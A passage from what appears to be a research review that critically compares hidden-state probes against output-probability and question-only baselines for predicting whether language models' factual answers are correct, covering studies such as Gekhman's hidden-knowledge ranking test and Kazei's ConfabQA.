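| Self-evaluation | 64.8 | 66.1 | 68.7 |
| Mass-mean probe | 70.5 | 69.5 | 71.6 |
| Logistic-regression probe | 69.2 | 71.4 | 79.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.7 | 76.1 | 85.2 |

Averaged over the two probes, the gain over the stronger baseline is 5.10, 4.35 and 6.69 points. The in-domain gain comes mostly from the two summary datasets, where the logistic probe reached 90.2% and 95.9%. Self-evaluation stayed at 67.0% and 66.0% in all three settings, since its prompt never included an example. GPT-4 wrote the false summaries but not the true ones, so a trained probe may have learned to recognise GPT-4's style. Without those two datasets, the gains over the stronger baseline are about 4.6, 3.6 and 1.5 points, and they shrink as the baselines' examples get closer to the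 test data. (The logistic probe alone keeps an in-domain lead of nearly 4.)

The choice of examples and threshold can greatly affect the probability baseline. On SciQ, it scored 68.1% when both came from HotpotQA, another question-answering dataset, and 85.2% when both came from SciQ itself. The higher score beat the logistic probe's 82.8% and the mass-mean probe's 83.6%.

The margin also depends on how well a model responds to the self-evaluation prompt. In the cross-task setting, self-evaluation reached only 59.1% on Mistral-7B, which had no chat training, and the mass-mean probe beat the stronger baseline by 12.8 points. On LLaMA-2-13B-chat, self-evaluation reached 72.7%, and the same kind of probe led by 1.2 points.

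Training the probes on ten examples per dataset worked about as well as training them on 800, so they are unlikely to have succeeded by learning from a huge number of labels, though ten from each of 41 datasets is still 410. The probability baseline could also use up to 800 labels, but only to set a single threshold, which limits how much it could learn from them.

The fine-tuned model learned from the same data as the probes and beat the better probe by 5 to 7 points in every setting. Liu, Chen and colleagues regard it as an approximate upper bound. When they applied the original cross-task probes to the fine-tuned model's internal states without retraining, the logistic probe rose from 69.2% to 75.2% and the mass-mean probe from 70.5% to 74.5%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened a distinction the model already made, which is some evidence that the probes had found such a distinction.

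### Two comparisons from 2026

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with weights compressed to 4 bits. On four datasets of up to 400 items, linear probes trained on 70% of the items reached AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000. Two detectors based on disagreement between several sampled answers reached at most 0.541.

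The sampling detectors were at a disadvantage because they had no labels and, more importantly, received only the prompt, while the probes received both the prompt and the candidate answer being judged. If each prompt occurs once with a true answer and once with a false one, any score computed from the prompt alone has the same distribution for both classes, so its expected AUROC is 0.5 however good the detector is. Aiersilan acknowledges this mismatch and expects sampling to do better when the model's own answers are being judged. Log-probability and P(True) would have been fairer baselines because both take the candidate answer into account, but the comparison includes neither.

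Some of the probe scores also need checking. The synthetic dataset has 400 items built from only 78 facts, and Aiersilan didn't group items by fact when splitting them, so memorisation could account for the AUROC of 1.000. On HaluEval, which has false answers written by GPT, a measure of how widely the first layer spreads its attention reached 0.941 on Llama-3.1-8B without a trained classifier. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the supporting passage when the answer is right, but a difference in answer length might have a similar effect.

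Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used far fewer labels. For each of fifty questions, they scaled the hidden states to length 1, averaged those for the wrong answers, and subtracted the result from the state for the correct answer:

$$d_i = \tilde h(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{|W_i|}\sum_{w \in W_i} \tilde h(q_i, w)$$

The method averages the $d_i$ to get a direction, then scores each candidate by projecting its hidden state onto that direction. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option school science questions, this score separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.693 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, compared with 0.578 for log-probability.

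Armstrong and colleagues say their method trains no classifier, but the direction is close to a mass-mean probe and depends on labels in the same way. They used about 200 labelled answers from fifty questions, and a further 20% of the held-out questions to choose the layer. Log-probability used no labels. A logistic-regression probe trained on the same fifty questions was within 2.1 points of the direction's accuracy. This shows that the direction is an efficient probe, but it doesn't address the imbalance in labels between the direction and log-probability.

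The format of the baseline matters too. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) estimates that 31% of ARC-Challenge questions can hardly be answered without seeing all the options. For example, nobody can tell whether "puppy" is the right answer to "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" without seeing the alternatives. Both the direction and log-probability scored each answer on its own, so both had this disadvantage. But a test of what the model can output should also include a prompt that lists all the options and asks the model to choose.

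On TruthfulQA, a direction fitted to fifty of the benchmark's questions beat log-probability by 38 to 52 points across five models. A direction fitted to ARC beat it by only 5 to 13 points on the three models tested. Most of the advantage therefore required TruthfulQA labels, and the direction fitted to them may reflect how the benchmark's correct answers are phrased. On TriviaQA, using the ARC direction to choose among five of the model's own free-form answers gave 35.3% accuracy, slightly below the 36.0% from taking the model's default answer.

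### Equal labels, thresholds and prompts

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compares methods with more closely matched supervision. The researchers trained a small non-linear probe on a model's last layer and used the same graded answers to fine-tune the model to say whether an answer was correct. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. On multiple-choice MMLU, the probe was enough to beat the untrained baselines. When the model had to write its own answers, good performance required fine-tuning.

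Supervision differed widely across the five studies:

| Study | What the probe received | What its competitors received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liu, Casper and colleagues | Each dataset's training split | Query: no labels, one prompt. Control: fine-tuning on correct answers |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Up to 800 examples from each of at least 41 datasets | Probability: three or five examples and a tuned threshold. Self-evaluation: five examples or none. Fine-tuned model: the probe's data |
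| Aiersilan | About 280 training labels per dataset, plus validation data | Sampling: no training labels and no candidate answer. Attention: no training, best of three layers |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Fifty questions, plus validation data to choose the layer | Log-probability: no labels |
| Kapoor and colleagues | About 20,000 graded answers | Fine-tuned model: the same answers. Prompts and perplexity: no training |

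A fair comparison gives every method the same labelled examples and the same opportunities to use them:

1. **Labels.** The query can use them as worked examples in its prompt, and at least one competitor, such as a fine-tuned query, should be able to learn from the whole training set.
2. **Thresholds.** Fit them for all methods on the same training data, or report AUROC.
3. **Prompts.** If the probe may choose among 30 layers, the query should be able to choose among a comparable number of prompts, using the same inner folds.

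Using a probe also requires choosing a prompt. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that worked examples in the prompt generally made truth probes on Llama-3.1-8B more accurate. On MMLU, examples with wrong answers helped almost as much as those with correct answers, so the benefit probably came from showing the task rather than supplying facts.

Even when a fine-tuned query and a probe are trained with the same labels, the query's results need careful interpretation. Kapoor and colleagues found that models can learn to predict whether other models' answers are correct without access to those models' internals. A fine-tuned model or a probe may therefore have learned a general skill of judging answers.

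If only the probe was trained, its higher accuracy can still show that the information is decodable. When Armstrong and colleagues applied their ARC direction to world history questions from MMLU, accuracy rose from 42.6% with log-probability to 56.1% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B and 65.0% for Gemma-2-2B. The direction was trained on fifty science questions, so it can't have learned any history from them. Unless it exploited a surface cue common to both datasets, such as longer correct answers, the information came from the models. But this is no evidence that the models couldn't have output those answers with a better prompt or a few worked examples.

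## Ranking candidate answers: the test for hidden factual knowledge (2025)

A probe that scores one answer per question can often do well by detecting only how familiar the question's subject is, because models tend to be right about famous subjects and wrong about obscure ones. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting many candidate answers to the same question and testing whether a probe ranks the right ones higher than the model's output probabilities do. A probe that detects only familiarity gives all the candidates the same score, so it can't rank them.

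### The pairwise knowledge score

For a question $q$, let $A$ be the set of correct answers, including different wordings, and $W$ a set of plausible wrong ones. The knowledge score of a scoring function $S$ is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\right]$$

Take the question "Who is the author of Middlemarch?" George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans, who also went by Marian, so three of these eight candidates are correct. The ranking is invented:

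| Rank | Candidate | Correct? | Wrong answers ranked lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | George Eliot | Yes | 5 |
| 2 | Jane Austen | No | |
| 3 | Mary Ann Evans | Yes | 4 |
| 4 | Charlotte Brontë | No | |
| 5 | Thomas Hardy | No | |
| 6 | Elizabeth Gaskell | No | |
| 7 | Marian Evans | Yes | 1 |
| 8 | Charles Dickens | No | |

The correct answer ranks higher in 10 of the 15 pairs, so $K_q = 0.67$. If the three correct names took the top three places, $K_q$ would be 1. George Eliot comes first either way, so the accuracy of the top answer would be the same in both rankings.

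$K$ is the average of $K_q$ over all questions, and $K^*$ is the share of questions with $K_q = 1$. $K_q$ is the same as AUROC computed within one question, except that ties count as zero instead of half.

### One good probe against every possible output score

The external scores were the answer's total probability, its length-normalised probability and P(True). The internal score was the output of a logistic-regression probe on the hidden state for the question and answer together. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if the internal score $T$ satisfies

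$$K(T) > \max_{S \in E} K(S) + \Delta$$

where $E$ is the set of external scores and $\Delta$ is a margin large enough to rule out chance differences.

In the formal definition, $E$ contains every score that uses only the model's output probabilities. Nobody can test all of those, so in practice the probe had to beat the three listed above. Gekhman and colleagues also tried asking the models to state their confidence as a number, but this worked poorly. One good probe is enough for the left side of the inequality, but the right side needs more evidence, because a single untested prompt that ranked the answers as well as the probe would overturn the result.

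### Questions, candidates and labels

Gekhman and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions covered four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. They chose these from 24 relations because the answers are specific and hard to guess. Professions, for example, were too easy to guess because a few common ones cover many people.

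The candidates for each question were the model's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next token, and 1,000 more answers sampled from the model. The dataset's own answer was also included, and had to be added for 64% of questions because the model hadn't produced it. Sampling makes the wrong candidates hard to distinguish from correct ones, because they are answers the model is likely to give.

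Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged which candidates were correct by following a fixed series of steps. Gekhman and colleagues checked 1,080 of its judgements by hand and estimated its accuracy at over 99%. Precision is more informative than accuracy here, because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1, and labelling every answer incorrect would have been about 98% accurate. Between 91% and 100% of the answers the model accepted were correct, depending on the relation. Accepting only exact matches would have missed 60% to 81% of the correct answers.

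### Training on facts the model already knows

The probe was trained on 2,000 other questions, 500 per relation, that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. For each question, the greedy answer was the correct example, and a wrong answer sampled at high temperature (a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common) was the incorrect one.

Gekhman and colleagues call this knowledge-aware probing. If the wrong answers in the training data were made up, the probe might learn likelihood. If the training data had one answer per question, the probe might learn to tell which questions the model knows, because most correct answers would come from those questions and most wrong ones from the rest. Pairing a right and a wrong answer to a question the model knows avoids both problems in principle, but they didn't test the alternatives.

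A probe trained with this method could learn to track likelihood, because a greedy answer is usually much more probable than a wrong answer sampled at high temperature. But a probe that learned only likelihood would rank candidates much as answer probability does, so this cue can't explain why the probe does better than answer probability.

### How large the gap was

The probe had a higher $K$ and $K^*$ than every external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. Gekhman and colleagues randomly divided each set of test questions into 50 groups and ran a paired t-test between the probe and the best external score. All the differences were significant at the 0.05 level. The same trained probe scored all 50 groups, so this test avoids the overlapping training sets that distort comparisons between cross-validation folds. It doesn't measure how much the result would change if the probe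 were trained on different questions.

| Model | Gap in $K$ over the best external score |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | about 49% (implied by the average) |
| Llama-3-8B | 14% |
| Average | 40% |

These gaps are relative. A rise in $K$ from 0.50 to 0.70 is a gap of 40%, but a margin of 20 points.

P(True) was the best external score in every case, and Llama's gap is small because its P(True) performed well. A comparison with answer probability would have been much less informative because the design puts that score at a disadvantage. The wrong candidates are answers the model tends to produce, and for most questions at least one correct candidate is an answer it did not produce in 1,000 attempts.

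A large gap in $K$ also doesn't guarantee better answers. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples, average accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable sample and 21.2% for greedy decoding. For Gemma, which had the largest gap in $K$, choosing with the probe was only half a percentage point more accurate than choosing the most probable sample.

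### Answers the model almost never generates

One of Gekhman and colleagues' examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", put to Gemma. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. With two correct candidates (marked ✓) and four wrong ones, there are eight pairs:

| Score | Candidates from highest to lowest | $K_q$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer probability | BMW, Volvo ✓, BMW Group, Stellantis, BMW engines, Volvo Buses ✓ | 3/8 |
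| Length-normalised probability | BMW, BMW Group, Volvo ✓, Stellantis, BMW engines, Volvo Buses ✓ | 2/8 |
| P(True) | BMW Group and Volvo Buses ✓ (tied), BMW, Volvo ✓, BMW engines, Stellantis | 5/8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses ✓, Volvo ✓, BMW Group, BMW engines, BMW, Stellantis | 8/8 |

The probe gets a perfect score here even though its outputs were only 0.465 for "Volvo Buses", 0.080 for "Volvo" and 0.065 for "BMW Group". With a threshold of 0.5, it would have rejected all six candidates, but $K$, like AUROC, depends only on the ranking.

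Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, though it did produce "Volvo". In more extreme cases, averaging 7.2% of questions, none of the samples was correct and the model gave the dataset's answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong candidate. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 95% of runs of 1,000 samples, so the missing answers are probably rarer than that, and sampling more is an inefficient way to find them. When Gekhman and colleagues added the missing answers to the candidates, the accuracy of the probe's top-ranked answer rose from 23.7% to 32.0%.

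Some of the 7.2% could be luck. With $N$ wrong candidates, a random ranking puts a single correct answer first with probability $1/(N + 1)$. For the spouse questions, the counts of judged answers imply an average of more than 200 distinct candidates per question, which makes a lucky ranking unlikely, but some questions will have had far fewer. Labelling errors matter more here than for $K$, because one wrong label can turn a perfect score into an imperfect one or the reverse.

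### What the probe could have learned from its labels

Gekhman and colleagues guarded against the possibility that the probe learned the facts during training. Their definition of hidden knowledge rules out testing for a fact with a probe trained on it, and they removed the test questions from the training data. Questions about spouses needed a further check. If Ann married Bob, a training question about Ann's spouse could reveal the answer to a test question about Bob's, so no one who was the subject of a question in one set could be an answer in the other.

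The probe may also have learned cues specific to each relation, such as which record labels are common. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing relations whose answers are hard to guess. In early experiments they also trained a separate probe for each relation and reached similar conclusions, but a separate probe can learn such cues just as easily. Training on three relations and testing on the fourth would be a better check.

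Wording is another possible cue. Correct training answers had to match the dataset's answer exactly, whereas wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, which can produce odd phrases. A probe could learn to prefer tidy names like the dataset's own answers, which Gekhman and colleagues added for most test questions. Ranking within a question doesn't remove this cue, because wording differs between candidates. The paper doesn't report an input-only baseline trained on the same questions and answers, which would show how much wording matters.

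### Whether a better prompt would close the gap

Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't optimise their question prompts and that a carefully written prompt might do much better. They revised the prompts until the models reliably gave answers of the right type, after which further changes made little difference. This is a reasonable way to collect plausible candidates, but it doesn't show that P(True) was as strong as it could be. The P(True) prompt had no worked examples, while the probe was trained on 4,000 labelled answers. Earlier comparisons with untrained queries had similar imbalances.

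In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe tested on logical structures it hadn't trained on reached an AUROC of 0.964. The difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" reached 0.887 without any training, so the model's errors came mainly from a badly placed threshold between the two answers. The gap was smaller in the 8B version of the model, where the probe reached 0.989 and the score difference reached 0.980.

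A badly placed threshold may also explain some of the gap in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), where probes identified the right option more often than the models chose it. It can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves $K$ unchanged. A prompt that improves accuracy wouldn't necessarily narrow this gap either. Four worked examples raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 50% to 82%, but they did so mainly by moving the threshold and largely preserved the ranking.

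The 8B result is more of a challenge, because the outputs of a model about as large as Gekhman and colleagues' ranked conclusions almost as well as the probe did. But the logic prompts contain all the necessary information, whereas a question about a record label requires recall. P(True) may be a poor way to express recalled facts but a good way to express the result of reasoning. The most direct way to find out would be to repeat the factual test with worked examples and a fine-tuned P(True).

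### Recall or truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, question whether probes detect truth at all. They argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned about the subject. A model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace is wrong, but it is drawing on a strong association between the two. Its hidden states may look much as they do when it recalls a fact correctly.

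The researchers gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth, and took one greedy answer for each. They then blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They classed a wrong answer as an "associated" hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as "unassociated" otherwise. Llama produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

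They then trained probes to separate correct answers from each kind of error, using 1,000 of each for training and 200 of each for testing, and repeated this with five random splits:

| AUROC | Llama, associated errors | Llama, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

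Fine-tuning Llama to decline questions ran into the same difficulty. The model declined 82% of new unassociated-error prompts after training on errors of that kind, but only 33% of new associated-error prompts after training on associated errors.

The probe's AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors could mean that hidden states contain some information about truth, but it could also result from the sorting rule. Every associated error depends on the person's name more than the average correct answer does. If half of the correct answers fell below that average and the other half depended on the name as much as the errors do, a probe that detected only this dependence would reach 0.75. The same rule makes unassociated errors easier to separate, since all of them fall at or below the average.

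In an earlier version of their paper, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025), Cheang and colleagues concluded that hidden states don't encode truthfulness. In the version published in 2026, they claim only that hidden states mainly reflect recall. This claim is easier to defend, because a probe's failure to detect truth doesn't show that the information is absent.

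Cheang and colleagues compared single answers to different questions, whereas Gekhman and colleagues ranked answers to the same question and trained their probe only on questions the model could answer, so the two experiments don't directly contradict each other. But the strength of an association can also differ between candidate answers to one question, so the probe might give its highest score to the answer the model associates most strongly with the subject. The Volvo example is slight evidence against this, because the probe scored "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", the answer Gemma was most likely to give. A better test would calculate $K$ using only associated errors as the wrong answers.

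Gekhman and colleagues define a model's knowledge of a fact narrowly, as the extent to which a given scoring method ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. They don't require the model to know related facts, so it can count as knowing that Paris is the capital of France without knowing that Paris is in France. If Cheang and colleagues are right, even a perfect ranking may reflect strong associations that happen to be true, and the same process would sometimes rank a false answer first. A high $K$ is therefore good evidence that the model has stored something that helps to identify the right answer, but much weaker evidence that it represents that answer as true.

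## Probes against classifiers that see only the question (2026)

Ranking several answers to one question cancels out anything a probe could learn from the question alone. Other studies test whether a probe can predict, before a model starts to answer, whether the answer will be right. Some questions are harder than others, and a classifier with no access to the model may be able to identify the harder ones. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a preprint from November 2026, Vladimir Kazei measured how much a probe adds to such a classifier.

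### Separating old from easy

Kazei built ConfabQA, a set of 784 short factual questions about science, history, culture and cinema. They fall into three categories, depending partly on whether the answer dates from before the training cutoff, when a model's training data end. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model:

| Category | Questions | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
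| Well known, before the cutoff | 143 | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 153 | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 488 | 95 | 147 | 246 |

The obscure questions are there to keep "before the cutoff" and "answered correctly" from being nearly the same label. Without them, predicting a correct answer whenever the question predates the cutoff would be right for 482 of 631 questions (76%), and a probe that detected only dates could do as well. Adding them lowers the rule's accuracy to 68% (533 of 784), below the 70% achieved by always predicting an incorrect answer.

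A typical obscure question is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. Kazei acknowledges that the boundary is subjective. For example, "Who was the 27th US President?" also counts as obscure.

### Four question baselines

Kazei recorded Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model had generated anything, in each of 29 layers (counting the input embeddings). The probe is a logistic regression on 16 principal components of the state's 2,048 standardised values, evaluated with five-fold stratified cross-validation. Kazei fitted the scaling and the components on the training folds only. Varying the number of components from 4 to 64 changed the best accuracy by at most 5 points.

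Four input-only baselines used the same folds and labels:

1. Counts of words and word pairs, with more weight on rarer ones (TF-IDF).
2. Eight surface features, such as length, the year mentioned and the number of capitalised words.
3. Those features plus the question's domain.
4. Those features plus the domain and the category.

The fourth is generous to the baseline, since the category is a person's estimate of difficulty and isn't part of the question. Kazei reports the probe's best layer minus the strongest of the four:

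| What the classifier predicts | Questions | Commonest label (%) | Best question baseline (%) | Probe (%) | Margin (points) | Probe's spread across folds (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct or not, all questions | 784 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 | 3.1 |
| Correct or not, before the cutoff | 296 | 52.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 | 3.8 |
| Correct or not, obscure | 153 | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 | 6.3 |
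| Refusal or wrong answer | 549 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 | 1.9 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cutoff | 393 | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 | +9.6 | 2.2 |

On questions from before the cutoff, the correctness probe beat always guessing the most common label by 32 points, but it beat the baselines that see only the question by just 3 points. Much of the difference comes from the subject matter, because Qwen3-1.7B got 77% of the older history questions right but only 27% of the older cinema questions. Predicting "correct" for history and culture and "incorrect" for science and cinema would be right 71% of the time.

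All three correctness margins are smaller than the standard deviation of the probe's accuracy across folds. This is only a rough test, because the comparison is paired. Still, the results give little reason to think that this model's hidden states contain more information about correctness than the question baselines can detect. The margin for refusals is about four times the standard deviation.

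### The first word of a refusal

The refusal probe separates refusals from wrong answers, so it isn't strictly a truth probe. Nearly all of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". When Kazei passed the probe's direction through the part of the model that turns hidden states into words, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as". The probe seems to detect the word the model is about to produce.

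It did best at the final layer, where hidden states are one step from the output. There the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token $v$ as $\ell_v = e_v \cdot h$, where $e_v$ is a fixed vector for that token. It then converts the logits into probabilities, so that

$$\log \frac{P(\text{“As”})}{P(v)} = (e_{\text{As}} - e_v) \cdot h$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe whose weights come from the model instead of from labelled examples. Qwen3-1.7B has about 152,000 possible tokens and only 2,048 numbers in $h$, so barring coincidences, the full list of log-probabilities determines $h$ exactly. A probe on this layer can't find information that is absent from the output probabilities, so its only possible advantage over a particular output score is convenience.

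Some of Kazei's other data suggest how a simple output score would do. In experiments that pushed hidden states towards or away from refusal, Kazei first recorded how often unmodified answers began with a typical refusal opening:

| Model | Refusals with such an opening | Wrong answers with such an opening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
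| Llama 3.2 3B | 15 of 15 | 12 of 12 |

If the Qwen3-1.7B rates held for all questions after the cutoff, predicting a refusal from the first token alone would be right about 94% of the time, compared with the probe's 87.0%. The 94% is a rough estimate, because the sample is small and Kazei chose the list of openings after seeing which words the probe favoured. On Gemma the same rule gets 42 of 60 right (70%), well below the probe's 83.9% on the full set. That probe also did best at layer 19 of 26, several layers before the output. A classifier trained on all of Gemma's first-token probabilities might match the probe, but nobody has tried it on these questions. On Llama the opening doesn't distinguish refusals from wrong answers, because its wrong answers often start like refusals and then state something false.

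Beating the question text doesn't settle the matter, because the model's output would probably beat it too. Both the hidden state and the output depend on what the model has learned, whereas the question baselines learn from a few hundred labelled questions. A probe that only anticipated the output could therefore have a large margin over them. (Strictly speaking, the hidden state contains nothing that isn't determined by the question and the model's weights. A question baseline fails because it is a weak classifier, and a stronger text classifier would leave a smaller margin.)

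Kazei did not fit a likelihood baseline. Kazei reports that the average log-probability per token was about −0.10 for correct answers and −0.15 for the rest, with heavy overlap, and calls it "weakly informative, not a usable predictor". That may be true of this average, which covers up to 64 tokens of fluent text, mostly outside the answer itself. A score based on only the answer tokens or the first token might still predict correctness.

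### Larger margins on Llama

On ConfabQA, the correctness margins for the other two models were also small, at +1.7 for Gemma 2 2B and +2.4 for Llama 3.2 3B. The refusal margin was +16.3 for Gemma and +2.2 for Llama. Llama refused 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it did not answer correctly, so always predicting a refusal was already right 91.9% of the time.

The picture changed on samples from TriviaQA and from PopQA, a set of questions about subjects that range from famous to little known. Kazei drew 30 random subsamples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers and refitted the probe and all four baselines on each:

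| Dataset | Model | Answers per class | Average margin (points) | Lowest to highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PopQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 354 | +4.4 | 2.1 to 6.5 |
| PopQA | Qwen3-4B | 129 | +5.8 | 2.3 to 11.6 |
| PopQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 131 | +24.9 | 20.6 to 29.0 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 400 | +9.6 | 5.1 to 13.8 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 356 | +21.3 | 19.5 to 22.9 |

Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions, and refusals count as incorrect. Its probe wasn't only detecting refusals, because the margin was still 20.8 points on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA after Kazei removed them. Llama also has a separate refusal signal, with margins of 18.4 and 25.4 points. Model size doesn't explain the difference from Qwen, as Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage in Llama 3's training that taught it to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently and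 wrongly, but hasn't tested this.

Most of the gap between the two models' margins on PopQA comes from the baselines. With refusals removed, the probe was right 82.4% of the time on Llama and 79.2% on Qwen3-1.7B. The best question baseline was right 61.6% of the time on Llama and 75.9% on Qwen3-1.7B. This difference in baselines accounts for 14 of the gap's 17 points, although Kazei argues that a weaker baseline doesn't explain the gap. Qwen's errors were easier to predict from the question, perhaps partly because its baselines were trained on over three times as many examples. Sample size can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-4B's margin was also small with about as few examples as Llama's. Llama's hidden states clearly contain something that these text classifiers missed, but the comparison is weak evidence that they contain much more than Qwen's.

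Kazei also trained correctness probes on one dataset and applied them unchanged to another. This table shows average margins over the commonest label, a weaker baseline than the question classifiers:

| Model | Same dataset (points) | Other datasets (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +18.9 | +15.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +13.1 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +8.7 | −1.2 |

Llama kept 81% of its margin, but this test still counted refusals as incorrect answers. Llama refuses often on all three datasets, so a probe that mainly detected refusals would also transfer well. Gemma's worst result was 38.3% on PopQA, where always predicting that the answer is incorrect gets 80.2%. A badly placed threshold could explain Gemma's low score.

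### Grading, duplicates and the best layer

Several weaknesses in the design affect the small margins most. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers, and no human checked a substantial sample. When Gemini regraded all 784 answers with web search, its labels matched 87% of Qwen's. Under Gemini's labels, the refusal probe's margin over word counts fell from 7.7 points to 3.9, while the correctness probe's rose from 6.0 to 9.8. The conclusion that refusal is the stronger signal in Qwen3-1.7B therefore depends on the grader, at least when word counts are the only baseline.

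Kazei worked alone, with AI systems writing the questions, the analysis code and the first draft. An automated audit of the 400 unverified questions flagged 22 with wrong answers or false premises, 43 ambiguous questions and 63 groups of near-duplicates. Many of the 784 questions come from shared templates, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in {year}?", and the folds don't keep related questions together. Kazei argues that this overlap helps the baselines at least as much as the probe, which is plausible but untested.

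The probe's reported accuracy is also that of the best of 29 layers, chosen on the same folds used to measure accuracy. With shuffled labels, choosing the layer this way gave the probe an average margin of 0.6 points over word counts, and a margin above 1.3 points only 5% of the time. This effect is too small to explain the refusal result, but it is a sizeable part of a 2.4-point margin.

The 30 subsamples overlap heavily, so their ranges understate the uncertainty. Llama's margin averaged 11.4 points on ConfabQA's older questions and 12.3 on its obscure ones, and it was above zero in every subsample. When Kazei resampled the questions, using only the word-count baseline, the 95% intervals ran from −2.0 to 8.5 and from −3.3 to 11.8.

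### Prompt length as the only rival

A study of code used better labels but a weaker baseline. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 444 programming tasks and graded its code with unit tests, so the labels didn't depend on judgement. The model passed 40.1% on the first attempt. As in Kazei's design, the probe used the last prompt token, before the model had written any code. Di Cicco chose the layer and regularisation using only the training data, which avoids the best-layer problem.

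| Classifier | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Probe | 0.881 |
| Probe with prompt length removed | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

To remove the linear effect of prompt length, Di Cicco used linear regression to predict each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from the length, then subtracted the predictions. This leaves any non-linear effect in place, but three non-linear classifiers given only the length scored no higher than 0.657, so length can't account for the probe's score.

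Task difficulty might explain the probe's score. The tasks come in easy, medium and hard tiers, and Di Cicco didn't test how well the tier alone predicts success. In a hypothetical case where the tiers were equal in size and the model passed 85% of the easy tasks, 35% of the medium ones and 5% of the hard ones (42% overall), ranking tasks by tier alone would give an AUROC of 0.87. A probe that had learned only to recognise easy tasks could then score about the same as Di Cicco's. The study also has no word-count or likelihood baseline.

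*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) has a similar length check, using five-fold cross-validation on three datasets of true and false responses. Response length alone gave AUROCs of 0.546, 0.610 and 0.511, more than 0.34 below the probes. Again, this rules out length as an explanation for the probes' results, but not wording.

### Signals from the question and from the answer

Once a model has answered, a probe can also use the answer's text. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the question's contribution from the answer's, using 12 models and four question-answering datasets. They trained probes to detect wrong answers, then stopped later tokens from attending to the question's key words, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". If the probe's prediction flipped, they called the case question-anchored. Otherwise, they called it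 answer-anchored.

This sorting guarantees some difference between the groups, since the prediction changed in every question-anchored case. Predictions near the threshold also flip more easily, whatever their source. Two further tests are more informative. Replacing the question's subject with one from another question flipped the question-anchored predictions much more often than the answer-anchored ones. And when Luo and colleagues ran the model on the answer alone, the probe's output changed substantially for question-anchored cases but hardly at all for answer-anchored ones.

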